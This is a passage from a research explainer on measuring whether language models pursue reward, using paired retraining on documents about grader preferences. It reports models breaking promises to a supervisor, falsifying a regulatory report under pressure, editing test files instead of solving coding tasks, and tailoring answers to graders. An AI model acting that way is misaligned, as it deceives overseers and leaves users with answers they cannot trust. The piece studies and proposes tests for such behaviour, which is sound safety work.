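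The team also tested a choice with more at stake than quotation marks. In *Broken Promises Coding*, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

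| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise nine times out of ten when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. Anyone who saw only that copy would have thought it trustworthy. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

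The grader gap was also larger in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety lab, had trained two open models on coding tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short Python problems, measuring whether each model built a list with a loop or in a more compact way. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 in the one that cheated. The documents did not mention the cheating method, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit test files.

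### Controls and limits

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python problems, the gaps always correctly indicated which party the model was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and his co-authors attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and more varied training data reduced the lean. Even so, the size of a single gap is hard to interpret. Comparing the same model before and after training is safer, because any bias in the documents affects both measurements.

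A more worrying possibility is that later checkpoints just recall the documents better. The documents did come up more often in their written reasoning. When the researchers kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the grader gaps still grew. But on the ten tasks added to the original four, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the control is weak. The researchers found no better support for other explanations, such as longer reasoning or a growing disbelief in documents about users.

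In the promise experiment, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, and nearly all of the gap between the two copies comes from the other copy's fall to 9%. The early checkpoint fell well below its starting rate with both sets of documents, probably because documents full of broken commitments make honesty more prominent whichever party wants it. Comparing the two copies accounts for an effect they share, but neither percentage alone shows how a checkpoint normally behaves. The documents also described situations much like the test, so this result is less clean than the one on coding style.

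Each figure comes from a single retrained copy, so retraining adds some noise too. In a separate check with a smaller model, five repetitions differed by at most six points, although their documents overlapped by more than 80%. The trend over training comes from one run of one model family on mostly short tasks, none of which is ordinary question answering.

The method also assumes that a model acts on what the documents describe, which can be false even with far more text. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but they did not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that learning to reward-hack can cause. Højmark's team had to revise its documents and training repeatedly before the results became reliable. If a new model shows no gap, it may not aim to satisfy its grader, or the documents may not have worked.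 In the discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expected that more capable models might detect that the documents were false.

### Does training by reward make a model pursue reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a model trained with rewards need not aim at getting them. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these are usually about the task. Suppose someone rewards an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. This strengthens the AI's habit of recognising trash and picking it up. If the AI later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to seize it, because nobody has ever rewarded it for acting on thoughts about the button. Similarly, if the training took place in a blue room, blue walls would accompany every reward, but nobody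 would expect the AI to pursue blue walls.

Turner also rejected the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward-seekers. He pointed out that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that care about spreading their genes. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably goes with it, including finishing the task.

Turner's argument is a good one against the idea that a reward-seeking goal follows from the definition of reinforcement learning. Its weak point is the comparison with blue walls, because the walls are blue in one room, while the model is graded on every task. Turner conceded that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward for this reason. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed language models, which learn from text before they receive any reward. That text includes many descriptions of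 tests and examiners, so the thoughts Turner expected to be missing may already be present when reinforcement learning begins, and it could then strengthen them. A commenter on the July study proposed much the same explanation for its results.

The measurement supports that explanation for the o3 checkpoints, since their behaviour depended on beliefs about a grader, and this dependence grew with more training. It does not refute Turner's central claim. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward, and nobody gave the checkpoints that choice. They may follow a grader's rules because they take those rules to define the task, rather than because they value the reward itself. Under either motive, a model that gives whatever answer the grader wants is unreliable for people who depend on its answers.

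Related evidence from Anthropic is milder. According to a blog post by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness alone is not reward-seeking, because a model can detect a grader without changing its behaviour. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed some rewarded behaviour, but mainly habits of style and presentation.

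It is still unclear how general any of this is. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, notes that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and thought many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Its author asked for proofs or experiments. The July study is roughly that kind of experiment, while the exchange about Dai's post on counterfactual oracles included no experiments.

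### The same test for an answerer

The method can also be applied to questions of fact if truth replaces the second party. Suppose researchers invent several hundred reports by fictional ministries and write two sets of documents about them. In one set, as in the flood-report example, each report came out on time but the graders' answer key lists it as late. In the other set, each report was late but the key lists it as on time. The researchers train one copy of the answerer on each set. A user who needs the real answer for a decision then asks each copy whether a report came out on time.

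| Documents | Answerer that aims at truth | Answerer that aims at the record |
|---|---|---|
| Report on time, key has "late" | yes | no |
| Report late, key has "on time" | no | yes |

The measure is the share of "yes" answers from the first copy minus the share from the second. A model that aims at truth would produce a gap close to +100 points, and one that aims at the record would produce a gap close to −100. A gap near zero would be uninformative, since the copies may have learned nothing from the documents. This test has an advantage over a simpler one that changes only the answer key, where neither a truthful model nor a model that had ignored the documents would show any change.

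A gap of +100 would still not rule out every rival explanation. If the documents state openly that the report was on time, a model that reports what well-informed people believe will also answer correctly. This matters because an evaluation simulator may have learned to predict what a person would conclude without representing its grader or connecting those predictions to reward. New beliefs about grading would then not change its answers.

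In a harder version, the documents would therefore only imply the truth. They might include a server log from which the answerer could work out that the report was on time, while every journalist, official and grader in them believes it was late. An answerer that says the report was on time, contradicting all of these people, is probably aiming at truth. One that says it was late may only have failed to draw the inference from the log. Training another copy on the log, without the mistaken people or the answer key, would show whether it can draw that inference.

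Forecasts allow a finer measurement. One set of documents could describe the resolver from the earlier forecasting example, which misses some events, so that a 40% chance leads to "yes" in only 28% of records. The other could describe a resolver that wrongly records 30% of non-events as events, which raises the figure to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%. If the model aims at the event, both copies should forecast 0.40, but if it aims at the record, they should forecast 0.28 and 0.58. Forecasts of 0.376 and 0.436 would differ by 0.06, a fifth of the possible 0.30, as if the model gave the record a weight of 20%. Because a truthful model would show no gap, and neither would one that had learned nothing from the documents, researchers would also have to confirm that the copies had learned from them, for instance by asking each copy to predict the resolver's verdict.

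In either form, the most useful comparison would be between the same model before and after training under a particular scheme. The change in the gap would indicate what the scheme taught, whereas a gap measured only once may reflect the original model, as the 33-point gap for gpt-oss-120b shows. Both measurements would also have to use questions like those the answerer will face, because a model may seek reward on programming tasks and not elsewhere.

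Nobody seems to have published such a test for an answerer trained by erasure, on resolved forecasts, on its own labels, by majority vote or by peer prediction. One of the July study's researchers, when asked, thought the method could measure sycophancy, but said the team had hardly explored other uses. Forecasting would be a convenient place to begin, because the August comparison of five scoring rules trained gpt-oss-120b, and Højmark and colleagues have already measured a starting point for that model. Højmark and colleagues have also released their documents, but these are about coding style, so someone would still have to write documents about resolvers.
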